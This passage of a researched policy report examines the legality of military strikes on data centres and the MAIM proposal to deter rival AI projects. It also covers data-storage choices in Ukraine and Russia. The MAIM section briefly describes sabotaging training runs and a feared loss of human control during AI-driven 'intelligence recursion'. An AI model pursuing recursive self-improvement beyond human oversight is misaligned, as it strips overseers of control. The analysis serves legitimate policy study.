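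The rule that a strike must offer a military advantage also limits coercion. Hindering an enemy's fuel deliveries counts as a military advantage, but making its citizens miserable enough to demand peace does not. It is therefore unlawful to strike data centres to punish the public, though a strike meant to deny an army its computing may be lawful.

### States outside the Protocol

Russia and Ukraine are parties to Additional Protocol I, so its text binds them. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties, but customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law, still binds them. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, part of a legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that some states outside the Protocol accept its definition of a military objective as custom. Custom also bans attacking civilian objects and causing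 excessive civilian harm, and it requires states to take precautions. But custom has no single agreed text, which leaves more room for disagreement about details.

### Doubt about what is inside

Under the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a normally civilian object has a military use must presume that it does not. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023, having earlier denied that customary law required one. Germany's version of the presumption is slightly looser than France's. It allows a commander to conclude after careful assessment that a civilian computer has a military use, and requires the presumption only if substantive doubts remain.

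An attacker is never completely certain. Just Security suggests that how much doubt the law tolerates depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. So a commander would need better evidence to bomb a cloud region that serves a whole country than to bomb an isolated shed.

Good evidence of what a data centre is being used for is hard to get. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, points out that cloud software moves work between sites according to demand, and that providers hide this from outsiders for security and commercial reasons. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even providers may not know what a given building is supporting. Buzatu rejects ignoring military work because civilians share the machines, since that work helps an army fight. Buzatu also rejects treating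 every shared data centre as military, since that would abandon the presumption of civilian status.

### Proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. There is no formula for deciding what is excessive, and lawyers judge a commander by what it was reasonable to expect before the attack.

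The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If a cyber operation could block an army's access to its data without much loss of military advantage, the attacker may have to use that instead of a bomb. By the same reasoning, an attacker that could get the provider to close the army's account should consider doing so before a strike. The defender must also take feasible precautions, mainly by keeping military activity away from civilians.

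### One building with many tenants

Lawyers disagree about how to count the civilian part of a shared building. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that an indivisible building becomes a military objective in full if part of it qualifies, so the attacker leaves the civilian parts out of the proportionality calculation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the most prominent supporter of the opposing view, that damage to the civilian parts counts and the attacker must try to limit it.

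Suppose Varland is at war with Tarsia and wants to bomb one building at Port Sella. The building holds the navy's fuel plans, the payment system's servers and a hospital group's records. Under the American and Israeli view, Varland need not count the destruction of the payment and hospital servers, but it must count harm to people working in the building, damage to neighbouring buildings and any foreseeable deaths of patients. Under the ICRC's view, it must also count the destruction of the civilian servers.

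Others would divide a data centre into parts before deciding what is a target. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues for separate assessments of the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. Costa Rica would assess each computer, cable or router individually where it can be separated from the rest. This works well for a cyber operation that can disable one server, but a physical strike can start a fire that spreads to the others.

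Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, draw a much stricter conclusion from that problem. They cite the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations, for the view that a cyberattack on a whole data centre would be indiscriminate if the attacker could have disabled only the military servers. Since bombs usually cannot hit only those servers, they argue that bombing a mostly civilian data centre may be indiscriminate even if an army uses it. But a more precise method matters only if the attacker can use it. If it cannot, most lawyers would weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage.

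### Whether data is an object

States disagree about whether the ban on attacking civilian objects, which dates from a time when records were on paper, also protects data. Most experts who worked on the Tallinn Manual concluded that data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. Denmark, Chile and Israel broadly agree, but accept that deleting data can count as an attack if it foreseeably causes physical harm. Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data.

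Mačák (2015) argues in *Military Objectives 2.0* that data should count as an object because people can alter and destroy it. Otherwise, an army could delete a country's tax records without breaking the rules on targets, as long as it caused no physical damage. His interpretation would also make some data, such as an army's logistics files, a lawful target. The ICRC has not adopted a complete theory of data, but finds it hard to reconcile the purpose of the law with allowing armies to delete essential civilian data.

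A physical strike destroys machines as well as data, so the rules on objects apply whether or not data counts as an object. The dispute over data still affects how much civilian damage the attacker has to count. For example, a strike might permanently destroy a company's only set of accounts. That loss could be much more serious than the damage to the server, but the attacker has to count it only if data is an object. Even then, under the American and Israeli view of shared buildings, the attacker could presumably leave out civilian data in the building along with the civilian servers.

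### Backups and military advantage

UNIDIR argues that the attacker must assess the military advantage of destroying a data centre without considering any backups elsewhere. Just Security agrees that a data centre with backups can still be a military objective, because losing even one copy weakens the army. But it says that the attacker must take into account that backups reduce the military advantage when weighing it against civilian harm. Just Security's approach fits the law better, because the test depends on the circumstances at the time, which include any backups.

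Backups can also reduce civilian harm. If every bank in the building has a second copy of its data, destroying the first may cause only a short interruption. But an attacker cannot assume that every customer has a backup. The strikes in the Gulf and Russia showed that some keep only one copy.

Several strikes may also count as one attack. Germany holds that when armed forces combine different kinds of operation against the same installation, lawyers should judge the advantage and harm of the attack as a whole. An attacker might use similar reasoning to argue that destroying three data centres together would give it an advantage that no single strike could. It would then have to count the civilian harm at all three, and each data centre would still have to be a military objective.

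### Supporting a war economy

Commercial clouds help companies earn money and pay taxes that fund weapons. The American manual treats an enemy's ability to sustain a war as part of its "military action". Most other governments and the ICRC require a closer connection to the fighting. Under their narrower view, a refinery that supplies an army's fuel is a target, but one that only earns export revenue is not.

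The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the "War-Sustaining" Debate* discusses this dispute as it applies to Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil, which included at least 40 reported strikes in 2026 by the time of writing. The argument is weaker for data centres than for oil. Armies burn fuel, and governments can trace oil revenue fairly directly to the state budget. A cloud region supports so many kinds of business that, if economic value were enough to make something a lawful target, almost any large data centre in a country at war would be one.

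### Knock-on harm to civilians

Attackers have to consider the foreseeable indirect effects of a strike as well as the blast and fire. According to Just Security, these effects would include deaths from the loss of medical services but not mere inconvenience. People in Dubai who could not see their bank balances suffered no harm that counts in law, unless the loss of access led to something physical such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a system's function counts as harm when nobody dies and nothing else breaks.

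Moffet and Travers note that some transport, water, desalination and electricity systems run on cloud software. They argue that an attack could also violate the ban on destroying or disabling things civilians need to survive, such as drinking water supplies.

After Russia's strikes on Kyiv's data centres in September 2026, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that data centres carried missile and drone warnings that save lives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*. If Russia could foresee that a strike would delay those warnings and lead to deaths, it had to count them. There is no public evidence that this happened. But a drone that hit a data centre in Kyiv's central business district killed four people in the area, and such deaths count under every view.

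In 2024 the International Criminal Court set a partial precedent when it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had targeted civilian objects and that, where a site might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The precedent is partial because the warrants are not convictions, and because losing power and heating in winter is more dangerous than losing most cloud services.

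### The strikes in the Gulf

Iran claimed that the American military used the AWS sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Lawfare. If so, the sites could have been military objectives, but nobody has published evidence of this. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to have one in the future. It does not reach a final judgment because outsiders don't know what was running there or what Iran knew.

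Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, goes further. He told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. A war crime of this kind is harder to establish, because the attacker must have intended to hit a civilian object. An Iranian commander who honestly but carelessly believed that the US military used the building would have broken the rules on verification without necessarily committing that crime.

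The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to establish a target's role before striking it. The best public evidence against Iran is therefore its own media's statement that it struck the data centres to identify their role. In Bahrain, it is unclear whether Iran aimed the drone in the first strike at the data centre or at something nearby.

Moffet and Travers date the American and Israeli strikes on Tehran's data centres to 5 March, four days after Iran's first strikes on AWS. They think there is too little information to judge those strikes. The reported link between one of the Tehran sites and the Revolutionary Guards makes military use more plausible but does not show what the site was doing.

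### The strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia's defence ministry named a military use for almost every Ukrainian site it claimed to have hit. If real, these uses would often satisfy the first part of the test. Retired colonel Rustem Klupov gave a broader account in *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine's Military Command* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the strikes were meant to disrupt infrastructure that supports the state, the army and the economy, and would affect Ukraine's approach to negotiations. Pressure in negotiations is not a military advantage, but Klupov was not speaking for the ministry, and one strike can have both lawful and unlawful aims.

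Ukraine struck Yandex data centres to disrupt military planning and communications, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarises a Politico report. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, thinks the strikes probably violated the law. They could have been lawful if the Russian army was using those particular buildings and the expected civilian harm was not excessive, but there is little public evidence of military use.

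Yandex's supercomputers might have been the best legal reason to attack two of the sites. They could have been contributing to military action if Yandex was using them to train models on data from drone attacks, as Russia's plan for AI developers might have allowed, but not if it was training only shopping and search models. The possibility that the army might want the chips one day is too speculative to count as a military purpose.

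Even if the strikes had silenced Russian bots, as rumoured, that would not have strengthened Ukraine's legal case. Mačák told Politico that hosting bot networks or propaganda accounts does not by itself make a data centre a military objective. France makes an exception for a propaganda centre that sends out instructions connected with the fighting.

Retaliation does not legally justify a strike either. An unnamed official told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians that two could play this game, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russia's earlier strikes therefore did not excuse the strikes on the Yandex sites if those sites were civilian, though the wish to retaliate did not make the strikes unlawful if the sites were military objectives.

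| Site | Possible legal ground for the strike | Main missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE and Bahrain | Use by American forces | What ran there, and what Iran knew |
| Data centres in Tehran | Use by the Revolutionary Guards | Which sites, and what they did |
| Data centres in Kyiv | Military intelligence and communications | Evidence for Russia's claims, and harm to civilian services |
| Yandex | Military planning, communications or AI | Army use of each building |
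| Sberbank, Balakovo | Intended military use | Any plan for such use |

Most of these facts are secret, and courts may never see them. The International Criminal Court can investigate strikes on Ukrainian soil. It probably cannot judge the Yandex strikes as war crimes, because Russia is not a member and Ukraine joined in 2025 on condition that for seven years the court would not try Ukrainian nationals for war crimes.

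A data centre's owners have little hope of compensation if the strike on it was lawful. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, cites a dispute over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut near Cuba in 1898, during the US war with Spain. The cables belonged to a British company and Britain was neutral, but an arbitration tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States did not have to pay for a legitimate act of war.

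### The case for putting data centres off limits

SMEX thinks data centres should not be lawful targets. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares them to electricity grids and sewage systems, because striking a data centre can disrupt essential services for people with no part in the war. The group also thinks destroying data centres currently does far more civilian damage than it brings military benefit. Moffet and Travers go further, saying the law already generally prohibits such attacks.

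It is hard to find a general prohibition on striking data centres in current law. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* sets out the position that infrastructure shared by civilians and the military can become a target if it meets the usual test for a military objective, although its economic importance alone is not enough. States have given special protection to a few kinds of site, including hospitals, dams and nuclear power stations, and could agree to do the same for data centres, but they have not.

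Complete immunity for data centres would also give armies a strong reason to move their targeting software into them. Hospitals lose their special protection if an army uses them to harm the enemy, and a treaty on data centres would probably need a similar exception. SMEX partly accepts this, because it also calls on governments and companies to take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets.

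### The duty to separate military work

The defender's duty to take feasible precautions is the main legal basis for separating military from civilian computing. It does not ban the military use of commercial clouds outright. UNIDIR considers it unclear whether the duty requires strict physical separation, and which steps governments and providers are each responsible for. Moffet and Travers think the duty does require separate buildings, and they compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area.

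Just Security describes three ways to comply. An army can stay out of data centres that serve civilians, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence data centre. When North Korea attacked that centre in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. An army can also rent from a commercial provider but keep its work in separate buildings or portable units. If it has to share, it can at least avoid buildings that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

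Software barriers between customers help against a cyber operation, but they do not stop a fire from spreading. Housing customers in separate buildings does, though it costs more and may give an army access to fewer advanced chips. Israel has argued that large technology companies offer computing it could not get from state-owned data centres alone. This is a serious argument about feasibility, but it is stronger for a small country in a sudden war than for a rich one that has had years to build data centres.

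Armies also have an incentive to share data centres with civilians because an enemy might be more hesitant to bomb one that serves hospitals than a purely military one. Deliberately using civilians as a shield is illegal, but the intent is hard to prove when sharing also saves money. Even if a defender fails to separate its military work from civilian work, the attacker still has its own duties towards civilians.

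Much of the separation between military and civilian computing has to happen before a war. Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to build data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians later. The ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) likewise urges governments to consider civilians when planning where to put military objectives. Buzatu wants armies to stop treating large commercial clouds as the default place for sensitive AI work. She also proposes that governments, companies and civil society negotiate guidance modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document, a non-binding text on how existing law applies to private military companies.

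## The proposal to deter a rival's AI project by threatening its data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued that the threat of attacks on data centres could restrain the United States and China in peacetime. It named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The first of the strikes on data centres by Iran, Russia and Ukraine came a year later, in wars that had already begun.

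### How the threat would work

Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The proposal rests on the fear that the first state to control it could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. A state that saw a rival getting close would therefore try to stop it, first by covertly interfering with the training of its AI models, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking its data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the plan as also including strikes on the data centres' energy supply. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay for general readers in TIME by the proposal's authors, predicts that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on power. A government that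 expects sabotage has less reason to seek such a monopoly.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. They distinguish this from today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. They think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. They also think people are most likely to lose control of the technology at this point, which would threaten the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

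The argument depends on four premises:

1. Rivals can see the project in time.
2. They can disable it.
3. They would rather attack, and risk retaliation, than let the other side win.
4. Both sides understand what would trigger an attack.

According to the paper, states would attempt sabotage anyway, and its proposals are meant to make that sabotage less dangerous. It recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build AI data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

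### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers hold back because neither could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back, the retaliation would almost certainly get through, the weapons do not act on their own, and everybody understands all this. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these features and find the other three doubtful.

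Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the nuclear parallel is a teaching aid and that critics take it too literally. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to attack first to stop a dangerous project, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. The attacker therefore does not need a force that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also say MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter a rival.

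The proposal is right about retaliation but less convincing about sabotage that nobody can trace. An engineer who thinks a training run failed because of faulty hardware will replace the hardware and start again. Early sabotage can warn a government that worse will follow only if the government knows that it was sabotage and what it was for.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project of the research organisation RAND, Mazarr makes a more basic objection. Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able to strike first successfully and to stay ready to do so.

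### Seeing the project

The largest AI data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that Hendrycks and Khoja think they would be hard to put underground. They also think most AI companies guard their information poorly enough for a capable state to steal it, which intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to try.

A state that finds a rival's data centre still has to work out what the AI inside it can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. They can also improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign spy agency would have to estimate from a distance what even the developer does not know. Outside experts apparently misjudged even the physical state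 of Yandex's supercomputers, despite having satellite images of the damaged sites. Governments have better sources than those experts, but would need to be much more certain before attacking a nuclear power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can detect what it threatens to punish, and it needs the inspections to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with espionage and later add verification, including checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. That could solve the problem, but a state would then have to rely most on its threats in the early years, when it knew least about its rival.

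### Disabling it

Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The number of targets depends on the aim. Stopping one company's training run might require hitting only a few sites, but the company's government could then give it machines that belong to others. Russia's decree of November 2026 is a modest example of how a government could do this. It reserves a tenth of commercial data-centre capacity for approved services in an emergency.

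Cyberattacks would probably also only delay a rival's project. Developers watch a model's progress closely during training and can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Operators could limit the spread of a similar attack on AI chips by switching off the power. In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, where participants play the governments of the United States and China, sabotage often slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

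A single strike has an even shorter effect when a country's compute is growing. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and doubles its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves the country's plans for new data centres intact. In a second version of this example, the attacker also stops the supply of new chips for two years. The country then starts building again from the first year of its old plan.

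| Units of compute | After the attack | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Data centres struck | 10 | 110 | 310 | 710 |
| Data centres struck and chip supply stopped for two years | 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 |

After a strike on the data centres alone, the country reaches 200 units about six months late, and by the third year it has 89% of the compute it would have had without the strike. If the chip supply is stopped as well, it has 14%. Hendrycks and Khoja do count the supply chain among the weak points, and think a powerful state could block it for months or years. Blocking it would do China serious harm, because many of its own developers use American-designed chips.

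The table also leaves out knowledge, which survives the loss of the machines. Researchers remember the methods they have developed, and the developer can store a copy of a trained model in another country. If better methods let the developer reach the same result with half the compute, it no longer needs to replace everything it lost.

### Preferring an attack to defeat

A government would attack a nuclear power's data centres only if it expected leaving them alone to be worse. Hendrycks and Khoja think letting a rival gain sole control of superintelligence would be worse, because no state could trust another's promise to use it peacefully.

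Other researchers doubt that the advantage would be so complete. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way in every field indefinitely. To have this over a nuclear power, a state would need to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might steal the leading model, and that well-protected nuclear forces could remain usable.

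A mistaken fear could still start a war, but there is little sign of that fear yet. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former American official Jacob Stokes, finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr likewise reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Patell and Guest find that published views on the likelihood of a preventive war vary widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

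A state that attacks a rival's data centres also risks retaliation. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has tested the threshold for a response. But the example also counts against their argument, because if the warnings have kept other states from attacking the American power grid, they might keep China from attacking an American AI data centre.

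### Whether the threat would stop anyone

A state that fully expects sabotage may still carry on with its AI project. Suppose it would gain *G* from winning the race and lose *D* if a rival disabled its project, both compared with giving up voluntarily. If the chance of being stopped is *q*, racing brings an average gain of (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *D*, while giving up brings nothing. The threat therefore deters the state only if *q* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*).

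In an early response to the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that halting a project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, because the state loses the programme either way. In that case, the extra loss from being attacked rather than halting (*D*) is zero, and the state should race unless it is certain to fail. If *D* is a quarter of the gain from succeeding rather than halting (*G*), the attacker needs a better than 80% chance of success to deter the state. If *D* equals *G*, the attacker needs a better than 50% chance.

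Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat to cover only particular methods of AI development, above all a recursion. A state that complied would keep its data centres and most of their benefits, so it would have something to lose by racing. They also say the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

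This is a good reply to the claim that *D* is zero, but *G* remains a problem. The proposal assumes that superintelligence would bring world dominance, and the more true that is, the harder it is to deter a state from seeking it. MIRI concludes that sabotage alone is probably too weak and that an effective threat would have to include targets unrelated to AI. MAIM would then be a threat to punish the rival as well as deny it success, and the danger of war would be much greater.

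### Agreeing on a trigger

A fleet of AI systems doing all of a country's AI research would be a clear trigger, but companies are likely to get there gradually. If AI does half the work this year and 60% next year, no single increase looks like a reason for war. Critics call this salami slicing. MIRI adds that the trigger comes very late, since a state that waits until AI does all the research may have little time left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from that point to superintelligence at months to years, and that states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit if it turned out to be shorter.

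They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. The United States has long left unclear what it would do if China invaded Taiwan, and laws often rely on words such as "reasonable". But an invasion is easy to recognise. With AI, both the forbidden act and the response would be unclear, so a government could cross the threshold without knowing it.

Talks could narrow the uncertainty. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks, according to CNAS. But neither government is known to have proposed a threshold for sabotage.

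### The incentive to strike early

If a finished superintelligence could protect itself from attack, a rival would have to strike before it was finished. The developer would know this, so it would have reason to hurry and to hide its progress. Its secrecy would make the rival more nervous. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race itself causes this danger and that MAIM, with its agreed steps and inspections, would reduce it. They are partly right, because a frightened government might consider sabotage whether or not anyone had published a theory about it. But they ask states to leave their AI projects open to attack, and warn against protecting the projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A country that took this advice would also be easier for terrorists and ordinary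 criminals to harm.

Better protection against hackers could also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. The attacker would lose the milder steps that were supposed to give both sides time to back down.

Mazarr would replace the threat with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, supported by good intelligence and stronger defences. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. This is difficult because any penalty for breaking the promise may look small beside the gains from overwhelming power, and because a later president may have different goals. They think restraint becomes more practical if rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, since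 a modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack.

### After data centres came under attack

Mazarr's essay and *Demonstrating Restraint* both appeared before Iran's first strikes on AWS in March 2026. Eight weeks after those strikes, RAND published Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). It recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to get through the transition to advanced AI, rather than trying to win the race or restrict it. Events in the Gulf did not necessarily change Frelinger and Mueller's minds, since Patell and Guest were already citing them on related ideas in February.

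CNAS returned to the question of attacking AI projects in August. Stokes recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. TechRadar's article is headlined *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, but it quotes Stokes as calling missiles and bombs the "most dangerous" option, after theft and cyberattack. It also treats the Gulf strikes as evidence that bombing works, and says they knocked American military capabilities offline. The Intercept had earlier described any such effect as unknown, and it remains unknown.

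Kutuzov, writing on the investor news site Oninvest, contrasts the March strikes with the expectation in *Superintelligence Strategy* that physical attacks were unlikely. But the paper was discussing attacks meant to stop a rival's AI project. Iran had other aims, which RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* lists as hurting America's Gulf allies, using up air defences and imposing economic costs.

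The strikes support one part of the case for MAIM, since drones reached large commercial data centres and put some out of service for months. The strikes give less support to the idea that hitting a data centre stops the work done there. Yandex says it saved its supercomputers and moved them elsewhere. A developer with hundreds of thousands of chips would find such a move much harder, because few other sites could supply enough power.

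Russia and Ukraine are also a discouraging example, because mutual vulnerability alone did not preserve their apparent restraint about striking data centres, which collapsed within weeks of Russia's first strike. The United States and China might be more cautious, since Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

None of the strikes shows how one nuclear power would respond if another bombed its most important AI project. Iran hit American property in the Gulf states, not in the United States. Ukraine hit data centres inside nuclear-armed Russia, which responded with further conventional strikes. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, Russia had already committed its army to the war, and no one expected Yandex to give Russia global dominance soon. An American president would face a very different decision from Russia's if a Chinese missile destroyed a leading American AI data centre.

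### Force to uphold a treaty

Under MAIM, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. A treaty could instead set a common limit that its members enforce together. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on the most advanced AI and wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the limit, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". According to MIRI, the main assumption behind this approach is that states can detect dangerous progress early enough to prevent AI smarter than people.

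MIRI favours drawing the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and stopping a project early leaves more time to correct mistakes. But people would wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Since very large data centres already exist, a treaty written now would also need rules for supervising or dismantling them.

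The main objection is that enforcement could cause a war. A treaty cannot give its members a right to bomb a country that never signed it. Training an AI model is hard to describe as an armed attack, so the members probably could not claim self-defence and would need UN Security Council approval. The data centre would also have to be a military objective, and a site used only for commercial research might not be one.

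The Security Council could approve a strike on a small country that hosted a banned project, but the United States and China could each veto a strike on their own territory. Those two countries hold most of the world's AI compute, and both have nuclear weapons.

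## How states and companies protect themselves

A government that keeps its data abroad may put it beyond the reach of enemy missiles, but the company that runs the machines, or that company's government, can cut off access. Keeping the data at home avoids that risk but may leave all the machines within the enemy's range. Ukraine and Russia made opposite choices, and in 2026 each bombed the other's data centres.

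### Ukraine sends its data abroad

Before the war, Ukrainian law required government bodies and some companies to keep certain data on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law in February 2022, a week before the invasion, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*; the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) gives the same month. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) identifies Resolution No. 263 as the measure that let the government store its critical databases abroad.

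On the day Russia invaded, AWS staff and Ukrainian officials discussed moving government data to AWS's cloud. Within three days AWS had sent rugged storage devices into Ukraine through Poland, and technicians began using them to transfer the data. By the fourth month of the war AWS had received more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. The land registry also moved to the cloud, which gives Ukraine a safe record of who owns what when it rebuilds.

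PrivatBank, which serves 40% of Ukraine's population, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data from 3,500 servers to Amazon's cloud. Amazon says this took less than 45 days. In a later customer story, AWS describes a slower move, in which the bank migrated its main data centre in under 43 days but needed another six months for the second, finishing in June 2023. Both accounts come from the company that sold the service. Even the slower timetable is fast for a large bank, but a bank that waited until the first missile strike to start moving would still have relied on machines in the war zone for weeks.

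The copies abroad are safer partly because they are far away and partly because Russia would have to attack a country outside the war to destroy them. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from Lehdonvirta's research group, concludes that Ukraine's most critical state data is relatively well insulated from strikes. Internet equipment cannot all be moved abroad because some of it has to be near users, so a strike on Kyiv could still interrupt home internet access. But Ukraine's network is decentralised, and Bendett told The Kyiv Independent that Russia would have to keep striking a hundred different sites to be effective.

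In exchange, Ukraine came to depend on American companies. dev.ua's *There are Star Wars, and there are cloud wars*, published three years into the war, reports that Microsoft had given Ukrainian organisations cloud services worth more than $500 million, and that some customers' free periods had ended. Maksym Ageev, who heads De Novo, a Ukrainian data-centre company that competes with Microsoft, said one customer could face a bill of $200,000 to move its backups out of Microsoft's cloud. But De Novo also illustrates the case for moving data abroad, because Russia claimed to have hit its data centre in September 2026.

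President Trump was straining relations with Ukraine at the time, according to the same article. A co-founder of monobank, which uses AWS, was asked how he would react if the service suddenly stopped working. He answered, "I would be very surprised." The US government is not known to have threatened to cut off Ukraine's cloud access, but it has the legal power to do so.

### Russia keeps its data at home

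Russian law required companies to keep Russians' personal data in the country, and Western sanctions then made foreign hosting hard to use. DIESL argues that the law and the sanctions together gave Yandex and a handful of other companies a captive market, and more than 50,000 businesses came to use Yandex's cloud.

Most of Russia's data centres are in the west of the country. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to head Yandex's Ukrainian business, told The Kyiv Independent that about 80% of them are in and around Moscow. *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) cites an industry source who puts 80% to 90% of commercial facilities in European Russia, mainly in Moscow and St Petersburg. Both figures are rough estimates, and they cover different areas. If either is right, most of the country's commercial computing is within range of Ukrainian drones.

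The law doesn't fully explain this, because it required only that companies use servers in Russia, so they could have kept a second copy in Siberia. But most customers and engineers are in western Russia, so companies had commercial reasons to build there, and until 2026 they had little reason to pay to put servers farther away.

DIESL concludes that Russia is probably more vulnerable to this kind of warfare than Ukraine. The Russian state may be less exposed than Russian companies, since only about 5% of the public-sector web domains in DIESL's sample depend directly on Yandex. Russia has 4.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but a large share of it mines cryptocurrency and cannot host a bank's or a ministry's systems.

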